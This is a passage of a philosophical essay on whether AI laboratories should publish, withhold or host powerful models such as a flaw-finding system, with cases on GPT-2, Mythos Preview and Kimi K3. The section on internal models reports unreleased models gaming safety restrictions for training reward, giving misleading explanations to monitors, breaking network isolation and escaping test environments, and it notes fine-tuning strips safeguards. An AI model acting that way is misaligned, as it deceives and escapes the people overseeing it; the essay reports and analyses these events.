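A laboratory can also correct its estimate without consulting the others. It assumes that it is the most optimistic of the group, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case, and asks what the release is then probably worth. In one version of the model, where a release is as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two laboratories should release only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. If four laboratories adopt the threshold of 1, the chance that they release something with a true value of −1 falls from about 50% to about 9%. If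 the true value is +1, at least one of them still releases about 94% of the time, because there are four chances for an estimate to exceed the threshold.

Lastly, a laboratory can keep its opinion but let the group decide. It might follow a law or a professional code, or call for a majority vote and accept the result. If no vote is possible, it can publish only if it expects that most of the others would agree. American microbiologists deferred to a group decision in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

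The flaw-finding laboratory therefore has a duty to find out, as far as it safely can, whether others have the same capability and why they have not published it. If several competent laboratories have held back, it should treat their restraint as evidence that its own estimate is too high. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* goes further, saying it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to release a model with a reasonable chance of significantly helping amateurs to make biological weapons, unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision. The author holds this view despite thinking that such releases would probably do more good than harm, because they would help safety research and make the public more aware of larger dangers.

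### Objections to conformity

One objection is that progress often comes from people who defy the majority. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought nobody should leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the documents secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses Bostrom and colleagues' admission that the principle might not have improved history if everyone had followed it.

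Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. They add that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias in its favour did some good. They suspect that the curse is more dangerous in science than it used to be, because scientists now win prizes for being first. AI laboratories also gain from being first, but they differ over openness, and a company that earns money from a closed model has a commercial reason to withhold research. The principle is therefore more useful where the pressure to publish is strong than where everyone already prefers secrecy.

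*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as a collective-action flaw that affects every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can avoid it by adjusting their estimates, as a sensible bidder does at an auction. But they doubt that real people can do the full calculation, and the value of a release can rarely be expressed as a single number. Even without the calculation, a laboratory can see that it should be more cautious when it is the only one in favour of release.

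The percentages in the table also depend on assumptions that AI laboratories do not satisfy. The laboratories' errors are unlikely to be independent, since they read the same research and use similar tests. If they all made exactly the same error, ten laboratories would be no more likely than one to release by mistake, and the chance would stay at 16%. Self-interest can raise the chance instead. If commercial pressure led each of five laboratories to overvalue release by half a unit, the chance of a mistaken release when the true value is −1 would rise from 58% to about 84%. The model shows how the problem arises, but it cannot be used to calculate the probability of a mistaken release in any actual case.

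It is also unclear whom the laboratory should consult. Bostrom and colleagues mostly discuss a vote among those able to take the step, who are usually easy to identify, but they see two problems with it. People who thought the project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out, so the vote will favour going ahead. The people affected may also vastly outnumber the voters. If only the laboratories that have a flaw-finding model decide whether to publish one, the decision excludes both the laboratories that thought such a model too dangerous to build and the affected hospitals.

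## When withholding is itself something to answer for

Hospitals have no say in whether a laboratory publishes its flaw-finding model or keeps it to itself. If the laboratory withholds the model in deference to more cautious rivals, hospitals may go on running software with flaws that somebody already knew how to fix. Under the leading accounts of doing and allowing harm, the laboratory merely allows this harm, but people can owe an explanation for what they allow. Much of what passes for withholding also involves taking action.

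### Five kinds of withholding

Suppose the laboratory has finished its model and used it to draw up a list of flaws in hospital software. Months later, neither is public. The laboratory could be doing any of five things:

- *delaying*: it intends to publish, but not yet;
- *refusing*: it has decided not to publish;
- *concealing*: it hides the fact that the model and the list exist;
- *selecting*: it gives some people access and turns others away;
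- *keeping the model for its own use*: it runs the model for its own purposes and lets nobody else do so.

Delaying or refusing publication is an omission if the laboratory does nothing else. A laboratory that delays should be able to say what it is waiting for, such as a repair or a better safeguard, because an open-ended delay can turn into a refusal that nobody decided on. A refusal needs a reason that will last. For example, the fact that criminals don't yet have anything similar is a good reason only until a rival posts similar weights.

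A laboratory can begin concealing a model by saying nothing, but to keep it secret for long it usually has to bind its staff to confidentiality and give evasive answers to journalists, and perhaps to regulators. Lying to a regulator needs its own justification, even if nobody comes to harm. Secrecy also undermines one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, which is to treat other laboratories' restraint as evidence against publishing. If four laboratories hide the same model, a fifth will think that it alone has the model and can't learn from their restraint. One argument for secrecy is that news that something can be done encourages others to try it. That is a better reason for delaying public disclosure than for hiding the model from the people whose software it can break into.

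Selective access and private use, the laboratory's options (c) and (d), are both more than omissions. A laboratory that selects its users owes an explanation to the people it turned away, and one that uses the model privately is running a powerful system, so its only omission is not letting others run it.

### What could oblige a laboratory to share

The most general ground for a duty to share is beneficence, the duty to help others. Peter Singer defended a demanding version in 1972, arguing that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. A few months of engineering would be a small sacrifice for a laboratory whose model could protect thousands of hospitals, but publishing the model would also help criminals.

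*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) discusses Philippa Foot's case of a driver who can reach five people in time to save them only by running over one other person. Most people think she may not drive on. Shelly Kagan noticed that the doctrine of doing and allowing harm does not fully explain why. The doctrine concerns how the harm she would do compares with the harm she would allow, but driving on would also benefit the five. To explain the verdict, we need a further principle, which MacAskill and Mogensen call the Harm Benefit Asymmetry: reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them by the same amount.

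Publishing weights is likewise a single act that helps some people and may harm others. If it counts as harming, beneficence can justify it only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms by some margin, and there is no agreed way to say how large. If it counts only as enabling harm, the margin is presumably smaller. Beneficence makes a much stronger case for sharing things that help maintainers and give criminals almost nothing, such as finished repairs.

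A laboratory that already helps others by using its model to fix their software may still have reason to let them use the model, as another of MacAskill and Mogensen's cases suggests. You have the only vial of a drug, and you can either use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five people whom you cannot reach. Clearly you should let the five be saved. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that, other things being equal, we have no more reason to benefit people ourselves than to let others benefit them. So if outside maintainers with the model would close five times as many holes as the laboratory's own staff, the laboratory needs some other reason for keeping the model to itself, such as the risk of misuse.

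Public funding is a more specific reason to publish. A laboratory that has taken public money owes the public something in return, and this obligation is more like a promise than charity. But a promise need not be kept when keeping it would be dangerous. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a man who has borrowed weapons from a friend must return them if the friend has since gone mad, and his host agrees that he need not. The funder can also accept something safer than the weights, such as a report on the flaws after they are repaired. Companies that paid for their own research owe nothing on this ground, except perhaps for the publicly funded science they built on.

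Scientists also need to check one another's results. If a laboratory announces that its model can break into every major browser, others must take this on trust unless it shares some evidence. They seldom need the weights to check such a claim. The laboratory can let independent testers use the model under supervision. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw report, a short string of characters computed from the text, and release the text itself after the flaw is repaired. Anyone can then confirm that the laboratory had already written the report when it published the fingerprint, and criminals learn nothing useful from the fingerprint itself. This need for verification creates no duty for a laboratory that makes no claims, so it is not enough by itself to condemn concealment.

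Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) made a similar right a treaty obligation. The treaty binds states, and both documents also protect authors' interests in their work. More importantly, a patient whose hospital runs repaired software already benefits from the flaw-finding model without owning a copy. The right counts against a laboratory that keeps the benefits of its research to itself, but it gives little support to a demand for the model's weights.

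These grounds all weaken when sharing would arm a criminal. The duty to warn people in danger is different. Someone who has seen that a bridge is down should stop the next car, because doing so takes little effort, he knows who is at risk, and the warning gives nobody a weapon.

### Withholding a tool and withholding a warning

A good reason to withhold a tool may not justify withholding a warning, as software flaws show most clearly. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic could have given people the model, a working attack, a description of the flaw or just a warning that it existed, but the people who maintain OpenBSD needed only the description.

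Security researchers have a standard practice for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainer privately, allows a fixed period for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. The deadline discourages the maintainer from ignoring the report, and until it passes, criminals learn nothing from the finder. A laboratory can follow this practice without giving outsiders access to its model.

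Even a careful warning carries risks. When a maintainer releases a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new and find the flaw, which puts anyone who has not installed the patch in more danger. A hospital with old equipment may go years without the patch, so it needs a separate warning that lists which machines to disconnect or monitor. These risks are a reason to take care over how and when to warn. They would justify permanent silence only if hardly anyone could install the patch and attackers were unlikely to find the flaw on their own.

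A laboratory that withholds a model because criminals could do serious damage with it has a particularly poor excuse for keeping quiet about the security flaws the model has already found. If the model is that dangerous, those flaws are serious too, and other people may find them.

The duty is harder to fulfil when there are thousands of flaws. If a laboratory sent 3,000 reports to a project with two volunteers who could each check five a week, they would need almost six years to check them all, and might reach the worst flaw last. Until recently, many AI-generated reports were also worthless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said the reports he saw had been obviously wrong, then quite suddenly became serious. A laboratory that wants its warnings to be useful should therefore check them, put the worst flaws first and suggest repairs. It may also need to pay for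 help. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, with $2.5 million going to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

A duty to warn covers flaws the laboratory knows about. If it has never run the model on a hospital's records system, it has no flaw to report, though it may have good reason to think there is one. Whether it should look is a question of beneficence, and the answer depends on what a search would require and what else the laboratory could examine with the same computing power. But it would be wrong to avoid looking in order to have nothing to report.

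The duty to warn is stronger if the laboratory created the danger. A laboratory might, for example, say nothing after thieves copy a model's weights from its servers, because the news would embarrass it. Philosophers use "letting oneself do harm" for cases in which someone has set a harmful process going, can still stop it or soften its effects, and does not. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, argues that such cases resemble climate change in structure and that people who believe in constraints on doing harm need an account of them. Her thesis considers classing them as doing harm, as allowing harm, or as a hybrid called "dallowing". If they are anything more than allowing harm, the laboratory needs a better reason for its silence than a stranger who happened to learn of the theft would. The case is less clear if the laboratory took every precaution against theft, but even then it is the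 one that knows what was stolen.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In 2019 OpenAI announced that GPT-2 was too risky for general release, and in 2026 Anthropic announced the same about Mythos Preview. The Decoder compares the two decisions.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer withheld | The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters | General access to the model |
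| From whom | The public | Everyone outside Project Glasswing, which has eleven named partners and over 40 further organisations |
| Stated reason | Possible misuse, such as convincing fake news | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Plan for release | Larger and larger versions in stages | Test new safeguards on a less risky Claude Opus model, then release models of this class widely |
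| What followed | Full release in November 2019 | OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security researchers in November 2026 |

OpenAI's open-ended refusal to publish became a delay. In May 2019 the company adopted what it called a staged release, publishing a version, watching what people did with it and then publishing a larger one. Jack Clark, then its policy director, described this to the United States Congress as a prototype for responsible norms. By November the harms OpenAI feared had not appeared and similar models were available, so it published the full version.

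Later events do not prove OpenAI wrong, because whether a precaution was reasonable depends on what people knew when they took it. Nine months without the largest version also did researchers fairly little harm. The better criticism is that the delay could not have achieved much. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought that staged release was not particularly useful for work that others could so easily replicate, though she allowed that it might set a useful precedent. For several years, instead of staging releases, developers mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them.

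Anthropic gave more evidence for its decision. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully updated programs, and Opus 4.6 took control of one. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but maintainers can examine the individual flaws. In 2019, nobody could check in the same way how much fake news GPT-2 would produce.

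Anthropic also said it would make models as capable as Mythos Preview broadly available after refining its safeguards on a less dangerous model. Its decision is therefore a delay combined with selective access, and other people can hold the company to its plan. That would be easier if the plan included a date or a test that the safeguards have to pass.

### Publicity and power

Critics in 2019 dismissed OpenAI's announcement as a publicity stunt. The same charge is an obvious one to make against Anthropic, because a developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also advertising how good the model is.

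One reply is that people outside Anthropic had seen the same trend. In late March 2026, before the announcement, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued in an essay that AI agents would change both the practice and the economics of finding and exploiting flaws. Kroah-Hartman also described an improvement in bug reports. Both accounts support the claim that AI systems in general had become good at this work, which is not quite Anthropic's claim that its own model was far ahead.

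A second reply is that the motive matters less than the critics suppose. A company can want headlines and also want fewer hospitals to be hacked. If the danger is real, wanting attention does not make the restriction wrong, though it may affect how much credit the company deserves. If the company has exaggerated the danger, it has denied people a useful tool for no good reason. Those people are therefore entitled to evidence of the danger, whatever they think of the company's motives.

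The charge that selective access concentrates power is harder to answer. Project Glasswing's partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and one bank, JPMorganChase. Their competitors may have to wait. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which partners pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produces. Anthropic can therefore sell a scarce form of protection and choose the buyers.

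In Anthropic's defence, a hole in a widely used operating system endangers everyone who runs it, so giving the system's maker the model first protects many people who never use the model. This is a convincing reason to start with companies like Apple and Microsoft, but it does less to explain why one bank should have the model before other banks, which face the same thieves. Open-source projects also benefit, and Anthropic planned a verification programme to which security professionals could apply. The company could answer much of the objection by publishing its criteria for choosing partners, letting excluded organisations apply and reporting how many flaws in outsiders' software its partners had helped to repair.

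Publishing the weights would stop Anthropic from choosing who uses the model, but it would also let any gang with suitable hardware run it. The dispute over open weights is largely about whether spreading power more widely justifies giving such groups access.

### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control unreleased models far more capable than the ones they sold, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some of the models had learned to get round safety restrictions to earn higher scores in training. Others concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations that would satisfy the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too…*.

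Staff disagreed about what to do. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that the debate included whether the companies should keep future models for internal use only, and whether they should continue training new ones at all. Business Today mentions a compromise that would give outsiders access to the models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications.

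Axios's sources are anonymous, and the companies have not confirmed everything the sources said. But according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI itself disclosed on 18 November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. OpenAI now requires that the environments in which it trains frontier models have no connection to the internet. Earlier in the year, models from both companies had also got out of test environments meant to contain them.

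An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company accepted responsibility for monitoring training and internal use, and said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today reports that the company had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Anthropic's position is sound, but uncomfortable for any developer. If a model can do damage from inside the company, withholding it is only a partial answer to the question of what the company is doing about the danger.

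A case from Jonathan Bennett helps explain why. An earthquake throws you on top of another person, and she will suffocate unless you get up. MacAskill and Mogensen think that if you lie still, you kill her rather than merely allow her to die, and that you could not justify lying still even if it would save five other people. They are not sure what makes this killing, but part of the explanation seems to be that your own body is crushing her.

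A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers is in a similar position. If the model gets out of a test and starts breaking into somebody's server, the laboratory cannot describe its failure to switch the machine off as mere inaction, because its own system is doing the damage. There is also no gang to share the blame, since the laboratory trained the model, gave it the task and supplied the computing power. The harm may happen without any other person choosing it, whereas with published weights a stranger's choice comes between the laboratory and the harm.

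Internal use usually carries a much lower risk of deliberate misuse than release, since a few thousand supervised employees are less dangerous than millions of anonymous users. Its advantage is less clear when a model evades its monitors, because the most capable versions run inside the company first, often before their safeguards are complete. An internal model may also have more access to the company's code and computers than any customer would get.

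Internal use also makes it harder to demand an explanation. Outsiders can test a public model and complain about what they find, but they may not even know that an internal one exists. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, responded to the Axios report by saying that the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees who were raising the alarm. The Tennessee Holler, a news outlet, asked why companies should keep power and funding for models they considered too dangerous to release. A company that gains a private advantage from such a model, perhaps by using it to build the next one, has a particular interest in avoiding such questions. That is a reason for it to let independent inspectors see the model, even if it has excellent reasons for not letting the public use it.

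Not using a model at all would remove most of these risks. A laboratory that keeps the weights offline only has to guard against theft, and deleting them removes that risk too. But the laboratory then gives up the good the model could have done, including finding flaws in time.

### Whether doing nothing is the safe choice

A cautious laboratory might think that doing nothing is always at least defensible. Nobody can foresee everything that will follow from a publication, and some of it may be terrible. If causing harm is worse than allowing it, surely it is better to keep quiet. MacAskill and Mogensen's paralysis argument shows where this reasoning leads. They were not writing about research, and their argument applies to driving to the supermarket as much as to publishing a paper:

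1. Nearly everything we do has a vast number of effects that we cannot foresee, and we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones.
2. If we act, we bring these effects about. If we sit still, we merely allow whatever happens.
3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and also stronger than reasons for doing an equal amount of good.
4. Reasons for doing good are no stronger than reasons for allowing good things to happen.
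5. So we should do as little as possible.

The first step depends on how easily we change who comes to exist. A driver on her way to buy milk slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can decide which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so the delay can cause a different child to be born. Everything that child does, including having children of her own, then follows in part from the trip to the shop. Some of these children and their descendants will kill people in road accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and some will save lives.

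Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose that a harm we do counts as −2, a harm we allow counts as −1, and a benefit counts as +1 whether we bring it about or allow it. Suppose also that a distant effect is equally likely to be a harm or a benefit. Its expected value is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 if we act, and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0 if we do nothing. For a thousand such effects, the total is −500 if we act and 0 if we do nothing, and the benefit of an everyday errand, such as buying a carton of milk, is too small to make up the difference.

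MacAskill and Mogensen consider the conclusion absurd and use it against the principles in the third step. It is just as damaging to the cautious laboratory, because a laboratory that refuses to publish still acts. Its staff drive to work, hold meetings and train the next model, and all of this has unforeseeable effects on who is born and what they do. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine someone who tries to avoid such effects by sealing himself in a bomb shelter in Utah, and point out that he would first have to buy it, travel there and stock it with food. A laboratory that wants to seal off its model likewise has to hire guards and buy servers. If the mere possibility of unknown harm were a sufficient reason not to publish, it would also be a sufficient reason not to run the laboratory.

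The most natural objection is that we can ignore effects nobody could foresee, and James Lenman defends a view of this kind. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that the view needs some way to decide what is foreseeable, and that a fixed probability cut-off will not do. Suppose pressing a button gives you a small benefit but has a chance, just below the cut-off, of killing one person. If you learn before pressing it that it would instead kill a million people, with the same probability, you should obviously think again. So a laboratory cannot dismiss a risk as improbable without also asking how bad the outcome would be.

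They also reject the idea that harm does not count as ours if it comes about through someone else's free choice. In their example, you can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, who will buy them from a competitor if you refuse. It seems you should refuse, and they think the natural explanation is that selling the weapons would be doing harm, in the sense that matters morally, even though the dictator is the one who uses them.

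Their preferred solution is to accept that we may act if our actions aim to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The stakes of that aim are as large as the unforeseeable effects of our actions. But this permits only actions with that aim, so nearly everything we do would have to serve future generations. A laboratory could defend publishing a result for the sake of humanity's distant future, but it would have to defend its ordinary activities on the same ground.

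### Unruh's reply

Unruh looks for a less demanding answer in her thesis. She agrees with Lenman that the constraint against doing harm covers only harm that is foreseeable or follows directly from what we do. But this does not defeat the paralysis argument, because we can foresee that our actions will lead to *some* serious harm even if we cannot tell when, how or to whom. Someone who knows only that a chemical will eventually turn poisonous has a reason not to spill it into a well, even if she has no idea who will drink the water.

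She also considers whether we are entitled to take ordinary risks. People are allowed to use gas ovens, although ovens sometimes explode, because banning everything with a small risk would leave them little control over their own lives. Dropping stones from a balcony for fun is not allowed, because giving that up would be no great loss. But this entitlement covers only small risks, and according to the paralysis argument, our actions are almost certain to cause grave harm eventually.

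Unruh's solution uses three cases about a motorway bridge. In the first, Ann places a rock on the railing, from which it will probably fall onto the road. In the second, a rock is already there and she fails to remove it. In the third, she replaces the rock with an identical one that is equally likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the rock she placed hits a driver, Ann will have done harm in both the first and third cases, but she put drivers in new danger only in the first. Unruh thinks everyday actions are like swapping the rocks, because for any person who will live 200 years from now, our trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent her early death as to cause it.

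In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) defends the resulting principle that if an action does not increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the numerical example, the distant harms that we do would then count as −1 instead of −2. Acting and sitting still would both total 0, so the milk could be the deciding factor.

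MacAskill and Mogensen describe a case that challenges answers of this type. A town can buy an ambulance with an on-board AI that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to get a greater number of patients to hospital. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it. One could reply on Unruh's behalf that the ambulance increases each resident's risk of being run over, even though it reduces their overall risk of death. This reply works only if we should consider each kind of harm separately and not add them up.

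A laboratory with the flaw-finding model does not have to settle that point. If it publishes the weights, patients whose hospital installs the repairs may be safer overall, but patients whose hospital cannot install them will be in more danger. Somebody's risk increases whichever way it is counted, so Unruh's principle leaves the full reason against doing harm in place. The principle gives no such reason against publishing an ordinary result merely because it might one day lead to something terrible. It applies in the same way to a laboratory that publishes nothing and runs an unreliable model on machines connected to the internet, because this increases the risk to anyone whose systems the model could reach.

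## How publishing model weights changes the responsibility

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone, including paying customers. Once it publishes the weights, it can't switch off other people's copies. Supporters and critics of open models agree about this, but disagree about what it means for responsibility. One view is that a developer can't be responsible for what it no longer controls. Another is that, by releasing the weights, it takes on responsibility for everything it won't be able to correct later.

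### Four powers a host keeps

Suppose a gang is using the flaw-finding model to break into hospitals. What the laboratory can do about it depends on how it released the model:

| Power | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| To monitor use | The laboratory can check requests for signs of an attack | It sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
| To refuse a user | It can close the gang's account | It cannot let maintainers download the weights and stop the gang |
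| To repair a fault | One change reaches every user | It can post a better version, but each user decides whether to install it |
| To withdraw the model | It can end the service | It can delete its own copy only |

A host cannot prevent all misuse. The gang can open another account under a false name, and Tse and colleagues note that customers allowed to fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its safeguards. But a host usually has a chance to correct its mistakes.

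Control can pass to other companies within hours of a release. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The same day, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A customer Moonshot refused could have gone to one of the others. The licence requires large businesses that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, so the company kept a legal claim against some users. It can enforce that claim against a cloud company, but hardly against a criminal it can't identify.

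Running the full model still takes a lot of hardware, since the weights fill 1.56 terabytes. This keeps out many amateurs, but for less time than one might expect. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered version, so less skilled people don't have to remove them themselves.

### Why the safeguards do not last

Some safeguards are separate programs that check what a user asks or what a model answers. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave these programs out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. This training mostly changes how the model responds and may leave its dangerous knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can reverse the change with further training.

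Tse and colleagues report that a little further training often removes both a model's refusals and its apparent ignorance of dangerous subjects. Some evaluations have overestimated how durable safeguards were. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. For example, a hospital that trains a model on harmless records to make it better at paperwork may also make it more likely to help with an attack.

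Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because nobody can restore knowledge that a model never had. In studies from 2025, models trained on filtered data resisted later tampering far better than models that developers had tried to fix after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, such a model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it.

For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice exercises, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the results, and even the filtered model outperformed its predecessor. TechNode's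 *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were public.

Filtering cannot help the laboratory with the flaw-finding model, because the same knowledge makes the model both useful and dangerous. A newer idea is to confine such knowledge to a separate part of the model during training and withhold that part at release. Researchers have so far shown this only on a small scale, and without that part the published model would no longer find flaws.

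A publisher should therefore judge a model by what a determined misuser could turn it into, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

### The poisoner and the spasm

A laboratory may be letting itself do harm if it hosts a model and ignores its misuse, or if it keeps quiet about stolen weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two simpler examples. In Jason Hanna's, a woman poisoned a teapot this morning. A man drinks from it every afternoon and will die unless she warns him now. In Ingmar Persson's, a woman with her finger on the trigger of a gun feels a spasm coming on. Unless she suppresses the spasm, the gun will go off and kill someone.

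If the poisoner says nothing, she fails to stop what she did this morning from becoming a killing, but her silence isn't a second killing. Hanna uses two comparisons to work out how bad that failure is.

First, suppose she has time to either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. People who can save either one person or five should normally save the five, but it seems she must warn the man. Her silence would therefore be worse than merely letting somebody die.

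Suppose that five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over someone lying unconscious on a narrow mountain road. If staying silent were as bad as killing, she would be choosing between killing five people and killing one, and should drive on. But it seems wrong for her to drive on, so her silence is not as bad as killing.

Persson doubts that anyone can justify giving such cases a special status. This would require explaining why what I do now matters more than what I did this morning, which he finds mysterious, and why I should care more about rights violations I commit than about those others commit, which he thinks self-indulgent. He sees no moral difference between a death caused by a twitch in my finger and one caused by something similar outside my body.

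A host that learns of an attack through its own service and does nothing is in a position like these two women's. Its machines are doing part of the work, like the finger on the trigger, and it can still stop them. Unlike the poisoner, who meant to kill, the host did nothing wrong when it opened the account, and the gang chose the target. So the host's duty is probably weaker than the poisoner's, but it is stronger than a bystander's. If the host has only one engineer available, it should normally stop the attack running through its own service before it helps a rival with an equally serious one.

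Someone who publishes a model's weights can't stop an attack that uses them. If the publisher later discovers that a certain use of the model is dangerous, they can't contact everyone who has a copy, because they have no record of who does.

### What ends when control ends

Suppose the poisoner throws her telephone into a river at noon, so that by three o'clock she has no way to warn the man. She no longer has a duty to warn him, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But she is still responsible for his death because she poisoned him, and she is now also responsible for throwing away her means of warning him.

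A laboratory that publishes model weights remains responsible after it loses control of them, because it had full control over the decision to publish. It can't have a duty to close a misuser's account, since people can run the weights without one. A laboratory whose weights are stolen despite good security is in a different position, because it never chose to give up control.

The case for placing the whole burden of responsibility on the moment of release is stronger when a laboratory publishes a model's weights than when it hosts the model. Suppose a flaw in the model allows two extra hospital break-ins a month. A host that repairs the flaw after three months will have contributed to six break-ins. If the laboratory publishes the weights and criminals find them useful for four years, the same flaw contributes to 96. A publisher therefore needs much better evidence than a host that the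 model is safe before releasing it.

Evidence that a model is safe to release is hard to get. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Publishing the weights is also irreversible, and the publisher has to decide when it knows least about the model, before seeing how the public uses it.

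A publisher is responsible for what it does before and after releasing a model's weights, as well as for the decision to release them. Some of the most important decisions come earlier, such as what to leave out of the training data. After release, the publisher can still do some things to limit harm. A laboratory can tell hospitals which attacks to expect, help them repair their software and ask download sites to remove altered copies. Tse and colleagues suggest that a developer can also study abuse of similar hosted models to learn how people are probably misusing the downloaded ones. A publisher that hears of a wave of break-ins and does none of this is also responsible for failing to act, however carefully it made the original decision.

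### Responsibility follows control

In his essay *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues that responsibility for harm should fall on those who controlled the choices that made it possible. With open weights, different people often control those choices. The developer controls training and release, and the download site decides which checks to run on files. A company that builds a product on the model decides what the product may do without human approval, and users control any deliberate misuse.

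Suppose a hospital's supplier builds an assistant from open weights and lets it delete patient files without asking anyone. If the assistant deletes the wrong ones, most of the blame belongs to the supplier, who could have required a person to confirm each deletion or kept a backup. The developer of the weights had no say in either decision.

An obvious objection is that the developer chose to give up control. Suppose two laboratories have the same flaw-finding model. One hosts it and has to deal with every gang that gains access, while the other publishes the weights and does nothing more. If responsibility depended only on current control, the second laboratory would be less responsible because it had made the gangs impossible to stop. Any developer could then escape responsibility by making its release harder to undo.

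Buytaert's version of the principle largely avoids this result because he counts release among the choices a developer controls. He also grants that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last point at which anyone had meaningful control. On this reading, people are responsible for what they control while they control it, including the decision to give up that control by releasing a model.

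The principle still doesn't settle how much a publisher must answer for. Buytaert says the Drupal project is not responsible merely because somebody runs a fraudulent website with its code. That seems right, but Drupal gives a fraudster little that he couldn't get from any other publishing system. The comparison with Drupal works well for an ordinary chatbot but badly for a program whose main capability is finding ways to break into other people's computers.

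Giving up control isn't always wrong. Most people see nothing wrong with selling a car, even though the seller can no longer stop the buyer from speeding. Losing control is sometimes part of the benefit of publishing weights. A developer that could disable any copy of its model could stop a gang from using it, but could also cut off a hospital that refused to pay a higher price.

### The dispute of July 2026

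Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In its announcement, *Kimi K3*, the company said the model still trailed the strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model alarmed Silicon Valley by nearly matching them at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models.

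Twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, answered with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August, OpenAI had also signed and the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

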